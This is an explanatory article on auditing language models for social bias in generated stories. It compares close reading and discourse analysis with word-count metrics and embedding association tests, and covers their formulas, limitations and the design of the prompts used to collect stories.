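# Qualitative Discourse Analysis as a Way of Auditing Language Models, Compared with Word Counts and Embedding Tests

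## What a bias audit of generated text looks for

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of human writing, that produces text one small piece at a time. In a bias audit, investigators test the model from outside by collecting text it has produced and looking for unfair treatment of some group of people. Some unfairness, such as a slur, is easy to spot, but much of what auditors now look for is harder to see because the text is friendly.

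*Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025) examines stories that several models wrote when asked for a short story about a Black woman or a white woman. In one, Ana, who is Black, has a strength that everyone around her admires and that comes from ancestors who lived through slavery. In another, Emily, who is white, decides she no longer wants to work in an office, takes up fine art, sells her paintings in a local gallery and begins to feel like a complete person. Both portraits are flattering, and a program that scored the wording for warmth would probably pass them both. But Ana's story ties her to her ancestors' history, while Emily's lets her leave her past behind and start again. Bonil and colleagues accept either theme on its own and grant that both may match the lives of real women, but they object to how regularly the models linked each theme to a race.

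### A claim about a distribution

That word, regularity, decides what kind of evidence an audit needs. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and in ordinary use the software then draws one of them at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often. The same request made twice gives two different stories. One story about Ana shows only that the model can produce such a story. The auditor wants to know how often it does so, which is a claim about a distribution: the whole range of stories the model would write in answer to a prompt, with their frequencies. In the simplest case the claim compares two proportions,

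P(feature | group A) − P(feature | group B),

where the feature might be "the heroine starts a new life". The auditor estimates both from samples, using matched prompts, which are identical except for the group they name.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes harms that a single output can do from harms that arise across many outputs. A slur is harmful by itself. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes its doctors male far more often than any other gender may do harm in the aggregate. An auditor can find that pattern only by looking at many outputs together.

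Someone who reads generated stories one at a time can miss how much they repeat one another. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent four current models five variants of the request "write a story", a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. Slightly over half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had someone called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent there as in contemporary novels. In any one story, the lighthouse would look like a harmless choice of setting. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole narratives from ten models and human writers and found a similar pattern. A model's story can come close to an individual human story, but the models' stories resemble one another more than the human ones do.

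This sameness makes strong patterns visible in fairly small samples, but it can also mislead an auditor. If a lighthouse keeper appears in fifty stories about Black women, the auditor can't conclude anything about race from him until she has checked the stories about white women, where he probably appears too. A finding of skew therefore always depends on a baseline, the comparison against which a portrayal counts as skewed. The baseline can be a matched group, a census or a set of stories by human writers.

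The choice of baseline can change the finding. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line about a talking animal of unstated gender. Of 23,800 completions, 40.6% used masculine pronouns and 2.2% feminine ones; the rest mostly used "it" or repeated the animal's name. Compared with an even split between the sexes, this is a heavy masculine bias. But when 1,327 people completed a nearly identical line, 39.9% made the animal male and 13.4% made it female. The models therefore made the animal male about as often as people did, but female far less often.

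### Harm by portrayal

Emily's and Ana's stories can count as harmful even though they don't deny anyone a job. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among social groups (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020, *Language (Technology) is Power*). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring, where models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favorably than others, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist.

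One argument for caring about representation is that stereotypes in text later lead to bad allocation, such as a rejected résumé. Blodgett and colleagues found this argument in many papers that did not measure the later effect. They hold that representational harm is harmful in its own right, because language is one way societies keep some groups above others.

"A less favorable light" still describes Ana awkwardly, because the story plainly admires her. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer definitions that fit her better. By their definition, a text stereotypes when it treats members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders in some characteristic, and makes that characteristic a sign of authentically belonging to the group. The sentiment may be negative, neutral or positive, and they count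 glorification as a way to stereotype, with the "model minority" myth as one example. If generated stories repeatedly define Black heroines by strength inherited from enslaved ancestors, a Black woman who is tired or wants to take up painting starts to look like an exception.

Corvi and colleagues define two further kinds of act, demeaning and erasure. Demeaning text disempowers a group by marking it as different, without treating that difference as a sign of authentic membership. Erasure presents the social world as simpler than it is by leaving out distinctions that matter to people. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives an everyday example of erasure, in which a user asks for examples of talented soccer players and gets a list of men. The missing female animals are another example.

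*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes a separate category for harm to the futures that people can imagine for themselves. The difference between Ana and Emily is close to this kind of harm. An auditor therefore has to record what becomes possible for a character as well as how the text describes her, which matters more to the audit than whether the harm deserves its own name.

Neither reading nor counting can show that a generated text causes harm. Corvi and colleagues place the stereotyping act in the text and treat the harm as its effect in the world, but an auditor observes only the text. Showing that stories like Ana's change what anyone thinks of Black women requires evidence about readers. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which people absorb stereotypes of old age as children and later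 apply them to themselves. This general evidence makes it plausible that stereotypes in stories affect readers, but it does not measure how much generated stories add.

The difficulty also affects what companies choose to test. *Gaps Between Research and Practice* reports interviews with twelve practitioners who measure these harms. Nine felt that representational harms take more and different information to measure than other kinds, such as privacy violations. Some practitioners had colleagues who thought that models with safety training were so unlikely to demean anyone outright that measurement was not worth the trouble. That may be a fair guess about slurs, but it doesn't apply to Ana's case.

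### Why auditors ask for stories

A request for a story about saving money specifies only the topic. As Sojib and colleagues point out, the model has to supply everything else, including who the main character is, how old they are, what goes wrong and who puts it right. Such an open prompt can therefore reveal the model's tendencies.

Sojib and colleagues examined 594 stories from three models. In the stories about older adults, younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of cases, while people of the protagonist's own age did so in only 8%. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and affectionately tells him that it is for his safety. The line about Margaret in the study's title is praise that depends on expecting little of her. The study calls this combination of warmth and an assumption of incapacity benevolent ageism. Older protagonists solved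 the central problem of their story in 46% of cases and younger ones in 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Receiving help does not make a character helpless, so an audit has to record the two separately.

Finkley and colleagues note that auditors use short stories as test cases even when they are not studying fiction, because stories can expose associations that are less visible in a constrained task such as reviewing job applications. People also use language models to generate stories, and parents already read their children picture books made with Google's Gemini.

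The best argument for testing stories directly comes from *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares three short, artificial tests of gender and occupation, such as checking which word a model is likely to produce after "accountant is", with bias in three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English. Across seven models, choosing the least biased model by the short tests was no better than chance at identifying the least biased one in the realistic tasks. The comparison covers one type of bias and models that are now old. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so an auditor can't assume that a skew found in bedtime stories also appears in reference letters without collecting and testing those letters.

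*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a prompt for a bedtime story leaves the child's interests unspecified, swapping "daughter" for "son" should not systematically restrict the capabilities, activities or roles in the stories. This is a more usable standard of fairness than requiring identical stories for everyone, which would be a strange thing to want. It applies to patterns across many stories, so any one girl may get a story about kindness to animals, as long as girls as a group also get stories about rockets.

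### Two traditions of measurement

Auditors can check such a standard with two quite different sets of tools, which come from fields that until recently had little to do with each other.

Computer scientists began by measuring associations between words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, placed so that similar meanings lie close together. Lum and colleagues name two popular early measures built on embeddings, one by Bolukbasi's group in 2016 and one by Caliskan's in 2017. Both aggregate how close the words for different groups, such as "he" and "she", lie to words from some domain, such as occupations. Caliskan's, the original embedding association test, checks whether one group's words lie closer than another's to a set of attribute words. It is based on the idea behind the Implicit Association Test in social psychology. Word-level metrics measure bias by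 how often chosen or discovered words and phrases occur in the text. Later researchers added automatic scores for the sentiment or toxicity of whole passages.

Linguists approached bias through discourse analysis, the study of how texts build meanings about people and power through wording, framing, roles and omissions. One of its founders, the French linguist and philosopher Michel Pêcheux (1938–1983), was closer in method to the computer scientists than his present-day followers might suggest. *Pêcheux's Contribution to Discourse Analysis* (Helsloot and Hak, 2007) describes how he tried to break away from content analysis by building a formal, potentially automatic instrument that mapped how elements of sentences replace one another across a body of texts. Criticism of this approach later led him toward a theory of the unequal struggle between discourses. The British linguist Norman Fairclough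 helped found critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a social practice and relates wording to the power relations around a text. Teun van Dijk, a Dutch scholar with a background in text linguistics, is another leading figure in that field. Bonil and colleagues follow Pêcheux, and one of their starting questions was how the experiences the models allow Black women differ from those they allow white women.

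By 2020 there was a large computational literature on bias, which Blodgett and colleagues considered muddled. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. About a third gave no apparent moral reason for studying bias and often focused on system performance instead. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers could use "bias" for both a distance between word vectors and a toxicity filter that penalizes African-American English, without saying what was wrong with either. Blodgett and colleagues asked them to state which system behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

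It helps to do this for Ana and Emily before measuring anything. A first attempt might be "When users ask for a story about a Black woman, the model usually makes her the bearer of a collective history and rarely lets her begin again. This harms Black women, including those who never read the stories, by narrowing what they and others expect of their lives." Checking "usually" and "rarely" requires counting, while deciding whether a character is "the bearer of a collective history" requires someone to read the story and judge. Checking the claim of harm requires evidence about people, which neither tradition gets from the text.

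### What a reader records

Close reading means reading whole texts slowly and repeatedly, paying attention to how things are said as well as what is said. The reader turns this into data by attaching codes, which are labels for a passage or a story. A codebook defines each code and when it applies. Sojib and colleagues, for example, had each story coded for who mainly resolved the central problem: the protagonist, another character or institution, or both equally. A good codebook includes rules, written before coding starts, for ambiguous cases such as a story in which a grandson explains the banking app and his grandmother then pays the bill herself.

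The two kinds of code that matter most for these differences are role and plot structure. Role codes describe what a character does in relation to the others. In a scene of unequal power, the dominant character helps, teaches or makes decisions for the subordinated one. The daughter with the renovation plan is dominant in her scene and her father is subordinated, even if she is fond of him. Plot structure codes describe the order of a story's conflict, turning point and ending, and who brings each about. Emily causes nearly everything that happens to her. Her conflict is a job she no longer wants, her turning point is her own decision to leave it, and at the end she feels complete.

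A list of the words in the story doesn't show any of this directly. It may contain traces, since a heroine who decides things will tend to appear with different verbs from one who endures them, and a program can count verbs in sixty thousand stories in the time a careful reader takes to read fifty. The reader may also see what she expected to see. Anyone who runs or judges an audit therefore needs to know which differences its method can detect and how far to trust the result, whether it uses word counts, embedding tests or close reading.

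## How word counts and embedding association tests work

The simplest way to compare stories about two groups is to count words in them. An auditor chooses a category, such as words for warmth, and a program counts every match. Because longer texts contain more matches, she divides the count by the length in tokens, the units into which software splits a text. A token is roughly a word. For C matches in L tokens,

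rate per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × C / L.

The log-rate ratio then compares the groups:

r = log(rate for group A / rate for group B).

The log ratio r is zero when the two rates are equal, and swapping the groups changes only its sign. With natural logarithms, which all the examples here use, r is 0.69 for a word twice as common in group A's stories and −0.69 for a word twice as common in group B's. The expression 100 × (e^r − 1) converts r back into a percentage difference.

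Muthukumarana and colleagues applied these formulas to 62,711 bedtime stories for daughters and sons. Words for agency, such as those about achieving and taking charge, occurred 32.14 times per 1,000 tokens in the daughters' stories and 34.88 times in the sons', a log-rate ratio of 0.082, or 8.5% more in the sons' stories. Words for communion, meaning warmth and connection to others, occurred 49.33 times per 1,000 tokens in the daughters' stories and 46.00 times in the sons'. The differences hardly changed when a statistical model compared only stories with the same language model, narrator and country.

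Subtracting the communion ratio from the agency ratio gives 0.151, which means that the sons' stories had about 16% more agency words for each communion word than the daughters' stories. A single figure for the balance doesn't show which kind of word changed, so a report should also give the separate rates. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words.

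### Rare words and word lists

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which words matter can score every word in the stories. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a word's frequency in one group's texts with its frequency in all the texts together:

PMI(word, group) = log [ P(word | group) / P(word) ].

Suppose, as an invented example, that the stories about Black women and the stories about white women each total 10,000 tokens. "Strength" occurs 60 times in the first set and 20 times in the second, so its rates are 6 and 2 per 1,000 tokens and the log-rate ratio is log 3, or 1.10. Its frequency over all 20,000 tokens is 0.004, so its PMI is log(0.006/0.004) = 0.41 for Black women and log(0.002/0.004) = −0.69 for white women. The difference between the two PMIs is also 1.10, because P(word) cancels out. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*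 (Desimone and Alonso Alemany, 2026) uses this difference as its bias score, which is therefore a log-rate ratio.

Two more invented words show the weakness of all these scores.

| Word | Count, Black women | Count, white women | Log-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| strength | 60 | 20 | 1.10 |
| quilt | 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| lantern | 3 | 0 | infinite |

"Quilt" scores as high as "strength", but one more occurrence in the stories about white women would cut its score to 0.41. If every occurrence were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval would put "strength" at between 1.8 and 5 times as common in the stories about Black women as in those about white women, and "quilt" at between 0.3 and 29 times. The true uncertainty is greater, since a single story about quilting could contain all three occurrences. Ranking words by score alone will put chance results like "lantern" at the top of the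 list.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany reduce the problem by converting words to their dictionary forms and merging phrases that share the same content words, so that the Spanish for "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles he had faced" count as one expression. They also set minimum frequencies and replace infinite scores with the largest finite one.

Their method finds its expressions in the texts, whereas Muthukumarana and colleagues used fixed lists, mostly published dictionaries from psychology. With a fixed list, the auditor commits to a hypothesis before she sees the stories and can compare results across studies, but the list can fit the material badly. For career words, they took a list from the embedding test described below, which contains terms like "executive" and "management". A story about a girl who becomes an astronaut could easily contain none of these words. The list produced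 320 matches in the whole collection, and three of the sixteen models never used any of the words.

Discovery can find patterns that nobody thought to list. Desimone and Alonso Alemany, who tried it on Spanish texts about people with disabilities, give the example of "inspiring". The word looks harmless in any one text, and becomes a finding only if the texts repeatedly use it for one group and "reliable" for another. But discovery also finds words that belong to the topic, such as "cane" or "sign language", and someone has to decide which to remove. When thousands of expressions are compared, some will also differ between groups by chance. An auditor can guard against this by discovering expressions in half of the stories and testing them on the other half.

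### The Word Embedding Association Test

Counting treats "brave" and "courageous" as unrelated unless someone has put both on a list. Embeddings avoid this by representing words as vectors, with similarly used words close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used this closeness to introduce the first embedding association test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The Implicit Association Test in psychology measures how much faster people pair concepts that seem to them to belong together. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

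Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made word vectors from GloVe, a program that had processed 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe gave each word a vector of 300 numbers, derived from counts of the other words that occur with it in a ten-word window.

The test needs four lists. X and Y are target words, equal in number, such as male names and female names. A and B are attribute words, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score, the difference of two mean similarities:

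s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the career words. The test statistic is the difference between the groups' total scores:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y.

The effect size d expresses the gap in standard deviations:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together.

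A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary grouping of the same target words would produce a test statistic as large. The auditor pools the words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the statistic for the original grouping.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests, and all gave significant results in the direction already found in human subjects. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (d = 1.50), European-American names were closer than African-American names to pleasant words (d between 1.28 and 1.50, depending on the lists), and male names were closer than female names to career words relative to family words (d = 1.81).

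A large effect size can come from only a few names. In a toy example, each group has two names, with scores of 0.12 and 0.08 for group X and −0.02 and −0.06 for group Y. The group means are 0.10 and −0.04, a gap of 0.14. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.084, so d = 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67. By the usual convention in psychology, this is a large effect because it is above 0.8.

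The permutation test compares the real split of the four names into two pairs with the other five possible splits. The real split has a test statistic of 0.20 − (−0.08) = 0.28, and the others give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. Only the real split gives a value of at least 0.28, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The evidence for this very large effect is therefore slight. With two names per group, p cannot be lower than 1 in 6. The minimum is 1 in 20 with three names per group and 1 in 12,870 with eight, the number in the career test.

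With lists this short, the p-value depends on how the software calculates it. The original definition counts only splits whose statistic exceeds the real one, which would give the toy case a p-value of zero, a result that looks impossible. According to the supplementary materials for a later sentence-level version of the test, Caliskan and colleagues in practice fitted a normal curve to 100,000 random splits. The later version counts ties and checks every split when there are 100,000 or fewer.

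The effect size d can never exceed 2, and with two names per group its maximum is 1.73, so the toy case is nearly at the limit. Dividing all four scores by a hundred leaves d unchanged, so a large d can come from tiny differences in similarity. Adding 0.10 to every score also leaves d unchanged. All four names would then be closer to A than to B, but the test would still show the same "bias" against group Y. An auditor should therefore look at the individual scores before saying that a group is associated with anything. Caliskan and colleagues caution that their effect sizes do not mean the same thing as effect sizes in human studies, because the "subjects" are words.

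A WEAT on GloVe vectors measures associations in the web text used to train the vectors, not in any chat model's stories. To test generated stories this way, an auditor has to train new vectors on a large collection of them or take vectors from inside the model.

### Sentences, contexts and probabilities

In newer models, a word's vector depends on its context, so "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which adapts WEAT by placing each word in bland templates such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" and applying the same formulas to the vectors for the whole sentences.

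One of their tests is close to the subject of Ana and Emily. It looks for the stereotype of the angry Black woman by comparing how strongly an encoder associates names such as Aisha and Ebony, and names such as Allison and Emily, with attributes such as "shrill" and "argumentative" and with their opposites. Several of the seven encoders showed the stereotype. The test measures only that stereotype, so an encoder that associated Black women with inherited strength could still pass.

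The results were hard to interpret. Tests of math against the arts and of science against the arts concern nearly the same stereotype and should give similar results, but their p-values differed widely in three encoders. Three tests of names and pleasantness used successively shorter lists, which should have weakened the evidence, but it grew stronger in the ELMo encoder. May and colleagues concluded that the words on a list may not form one coherent concept for the encoder, and that the findings may not hold for other words and sentences. They also hold that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

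*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) found similar instability between versions of one model. Of its 21 tests for groups defined by both race and gender, 71% showed a significant bias in one version of BERT, an early Google language model, and 38% did in another.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) replaces the templates with ordinary sentences. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, sampled sentences containing the test words from Reddit comments and computed a WEAT effect size for many different choices of sentence. They then combined the effect sizes in a weighted average,

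combined effect size = sum of (v_i × d_i) / sum of v_i,

where d_i is the effect size from sample i. As *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) sets out, the weight v_i is 1 divided by the sum of the variance within the sample and the variance between samples, so noisy samples count for less. The combined effect was significant in every test, but its size varied greatly with the context. That variation is the more useful result, because it shows how much a single set of templates can mislead.

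Guo and Caliskan had access to GPT-3 but could not test it because its interface did not provide the vectors. An auditor who can reach a commercial chat model only through its public interface has the same problem.

Sentence-probability tests need less access to the model because they use only the probability it assigns to a piece of text. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains pairs of sentences that name different groups. In an example from Lum and colleagues, the people who "are alcoholics" live either in trailer parks or in mansions. The test compares the probability of the shared words given each version, so the rarity of "trailer parks" itself doesn't affect the result. The score is the share of pairs in which the model favors the stereotype, and a model with no preference would score 50%. *StereoSet*, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), includes similar pairs and also tests which sentence is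 likely to come next. Lum and colleagues point out that when a model's interface hides the probabilities, a tester can estimate next-word probabilities by generating many completions and counting how often each word comes next.

The quality of the items limits both benchmarks. *CrowS-Pairs* reports that when crowdworkers checked samples of items, 80% of its own passed and 62% of StereoSet's did. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined both benchmarks, along with two that test how models interpret pronouns, and catalogued pitfalls that threaten their validity as measures of stereotyping. A total score averages faulty pairs with sound ones, so an auditor should read the items before relying on it.

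### What the calculations discard

The following invented passage has 29 words:

"Ruth was not afraid of the broken pump. She studied the manual all morning. At noon Leo took the wrench from Ruth and fixed the pump. Ruth thanked Leo."

Suppose the prompt asked for a story about an older woman, and the auditor's list of action words includes "studied", "took" and "fixed". The auditor counts three action words, a high rate for such a short text, and attributes them all to Ruth's group, although Leo performs two of the three actions. Muthukumarana and colleagues also count words across all the characters in a story, so they describe their results as shifts in the story's language.

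If Ruth and Leo trade places in the last two sentences, Ruth takes the wrench from Leo and fixes the pump, and Leo thanks her. This changes who solves the problem but leaves every word count the same. Counting phrases would help a little, but rare phrases have to be pooled into classes before they can be counted, and the pooling does not preserve word order, so "Ruth thanked Leo" and "Leo thanked Ruth" would fall into one class.

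Word counts can also mishandle negation. A plain count of fear words includes "afraid" even though the text says Ruth isn't afraid. Muthukumarana and colleagues use a program that prevents this error by dropping negated matches, but it doesn't add them to the opposite category, so Ruth's calm isn't recorded.

A WEAT would use the passage only if the auditor had trained vectors on many such stories. Even then, "Ruth" is two words from "fixed" and "Leo" is seven words away, so a method that learns from neighboring words would associate the repair with Ruth at least as strongly as with Leo, who made it. SEAT would replace the story with "This is Ruth." A contextual vector for "Ruth" may well differ depending on who makes the repair, but CEAT reduces that vector to its distance from two word lists and pools the result with thousands of others.

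A sentence-probability test does better here because it directly compares who acts on whom. An auditor can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Leo took the wrench from Ruth" than to "Ruth took the wrench from Leo". But she has to think of the sentences first, and the comparison leaves out the rest of the story. Ruth spends the morning with the manual before Leo arrives, so his arrival reads as an interruption. If Leo had fixed the pump at dawn and Ruth had studied the manual afterwards to learn how, the story would have been about her curiosity.

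Events that never happen in the stories are even harder to measure. For example, a thousand stories might include no older woman who repairs anything. A word count can show this if no other character in the older women's stories repairs anything, and if "repaired" is either on the list of words to count or common in the matched stories about younger women. If something never happens in either group's stories, comparing the groups will not reveal its absence.

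### Links between scores and behavior

Even as measures of association, embedding scores depend heavily on the word lists used. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that the existing Spanish version of WEAT translated English words too literally. Its nouns for both science and art were almost all grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to lie close together, so the results were misleading. Lists also cover only the biases their makers think of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that an expert in the United States might never test Indian surnames for caste bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a separate, mathematical objection, a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and others that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

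Whether the scores predict a system's behavior matters more for an audit. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings, deliberately varied how biased they were, and built each into working systems. Some systems detected hate speech, and others identified whom a pronoun refers to. In sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun is "she". Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation between WEAT scores and the systems' bias that held across tasks and languages. On the pronoun task, they found a moderate correlation for one embedding method and none for the other.

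Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the choice of word lists explained the weak correlations. The standard lists concern careers, math and science, while the pronoun test concerns particular occupations. With the standard lists, the correlations across 45 embeddings lay between −0.22 and 0.11. When Katô and Miyao took the WEAT words from the pronoun test, the correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a different embedding-type measure correlated strongly with behavior, but that the correlation fell to r² = 0.025 once the test data no longer matched.

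Embedding scores therefore have some predictive value. On the hate-speech task, however, WEAT's correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so its meaning depends on how the words work together. In this respect, stories are far more like the tweets than like the pronoun test, in which the system only has to link one listed word to another. Even on the pronoun test, a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences remained when the WEAT score was zero.

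These experiments used older embeddings and classification tasks, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that text generation would be a better place to look for representational harm. Lum and colleagues found that short tests failed to identify the least biased storytelling model, which suggests that examining generated text would also be better than using probability tests on chat models.

Muthukumarana and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 3B, a small current model. They could easily tell from its internal vectors whether the prompt had mentioned a daughter or a son. They then swapped in the vector from the opposite prompt, at the last token of the prompt and at three different depths in the model, and measured the agency and communion words in the resulting stories. None of the twelve comparisons showed a larger effect than random changes of the same size. The swaps may have missed the places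 that matter, so the vectors may still influence the stories. But the result shows that finding gender in a model's vectors isn't enough to identify what shapes its stories.

### Cost, repeatability and small shifts

The calculations still have practical advantages over reading. They are quick to do, and GESIS's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a beginners' tutorial from a German social science institute, takes about 15 minutes. They are also exactly repeatable. Anyone who uses the same texts, lists and settings will get the same word count, and the same WEAT result if the test checks every split. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors partly for this reason, and a replication package (2024) lets anyone rerun their analysis and adds confidence intervals.

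Association tests can also describe human writing well. Caliskan and colleagues used a related score to measure how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned toward female words. The scores had a 0.90 correlation with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but recommend it for studying human texts.

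Word counts are good at finding small shifts in large collections. The drop in communion words that Muthukumarana and colleagues found amounts to about one word for every two 150-word stories. Nearly every story for either sex contained some communion words, so someone reading the stories one by one would almost certainly miss the difference. Counting more than half a million matches put the drop at between 6% and 7.5%.

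## Designing the prompts and collecting the stories

Word counts and close reading can use the same stories, so a flaw in how an auditor collects them damages either kind of result. She can reread a story she misunderstood, but if the prompts for two groups differed in a way she didn't intend, she has to collect the stories again.

### Naming the group or leaving it open

The auditor first decides whether the prompt will specify the character's identity, such as race or gender. Stories written from "Write a short story about a Black woman" show how the model portrays her, while those from "Write a short story about a doctor" show whom the model puts in the role. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) argue for prompts that leave identity unspecified. They say that most earlier studies named the group, although users can also encounter bias when their prompts don't mention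 anyone's race or gender.

Only an open prompt can reveal that a group is missing, but it produces few stories about groups that the model seldom writes about. Only 2.2% of the talking-animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected had a female animal, so an auditor would need about 2,300 stories to find 50 with one. Naming the group in the prompt would produce 50 such stories from 50 requests. However, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that direct mentions of race can trigger safeguards that hide how a model otherwise behaves.

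An audit can use both prompts that name a nationality and prompts that don't. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories from each of 236 countries and for another 50 with no nationality in the prompt. The stories without a nationality show what the model writes by default. In the typical Norwegian story, a girl in a small village meets forest spirits who warn her of a threat, and she organizes the community against it. The heroes of the American and Ghanaian stories also save a small place by bringing its people together, and only the spirits set the Norwegian stories apart from these. Someone who read only the Norwegian stories might mistake the shared plot for a stereotype of Norway.

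Abeliuk and colleagues separate audits of how a model describes a group from audits of how it treats a user who belongs to that group. The prompt "I am a Black woman. Write me a story" fits the second kind. A request for a bedtime story for a daughter or a son falls between the two, because the child is the listener and may also be the main character.

### Matched prompts, names and unequal scenes

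A template makes it easy to write matched prompts. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) uses one that asks for a realistic story of at most ten sentences featuring John at school. An auditor can replace "John" with another name or identity and "school" with another place. A second template puts characters from two groups in the same place, which lets the auditor see who takes the lead. She should run it with the characters in both orders, since the model may favor whoever is named first.

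A name can signal identity without stating it, as in ordinary requests, but it usually signals several things at once. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, a name that suggests both ethnicity and social class in Chile, whereas Javier and Javiera differ in gender. If stories about María Quispe differ from stories about Emily, the cause could be ethnicity, class or the surname itself. Abeliuk and colleagues accept such mixtures as realistic and advise treating the result as a response to everything the name signals. An auditor who wants to isolate race should also state it outright in some prompts and use several names for each group, so that one unusual name can't produce the finding.

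With open prompts, the model generates the characters' names, and the auditor has to work out what race each name suggests. Shieh and colleagues did this using the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. If 70% of the voters with some name were white and 20% were Black, each character with that name would add 0.7 to the white total and 0.2 to the Black total. This method works for totals over thousands of stories, but not for identifying the race of any one character.

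The choice of scene in a prompt matters as much as the choice of name. Shieh and colleagues wrote each of their 50 scenarios in a power-neutral and a power-laden version. For example, two romantic partners go on a date in the power-neutral version, and one of them pays the bill in the power-laden version. In other power-laden prompts, a doctor treats a patient in need or a star student mentors someone. Auditors have also used such prompts to compare nationalities.

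A power-laden prompt guarantees a dominant and a subordinated character in every story, so the auditor can count which groups fill each role. She can't attribute the inequality itself to the model, because the prompt required it. She needs the power-neutral version to find out whether the model writes unequal scenes when the prompt doesn't require them.

### Language, access and temperature

The prompt should also state the language of the story. Rettberg and Wigers put the word "potential" into their prompt, as in "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", because the model had otherwise often summarized existing novels. When they later tried removing it, the stories were usually in the language of each country. Even in their final collection, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories are in those languages, while all the Norwegian ones are in English, so a word count across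 these countries would partly compare languages.

Grammar can also create a false finding. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism piece about animals in children's books, mentions that the Spanish word for frog, "la rana", is always feminine. If a model makes frogs female in its stories, grammar could be the reason in Spanish but not in English.

Researchers next choose whether to collect the stories through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model. An API makes it easy to collect thousands of stories, but as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, it isn't what chatbot users encounter. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On a test of social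 bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse on the chat website (90.8% against 93.9%).

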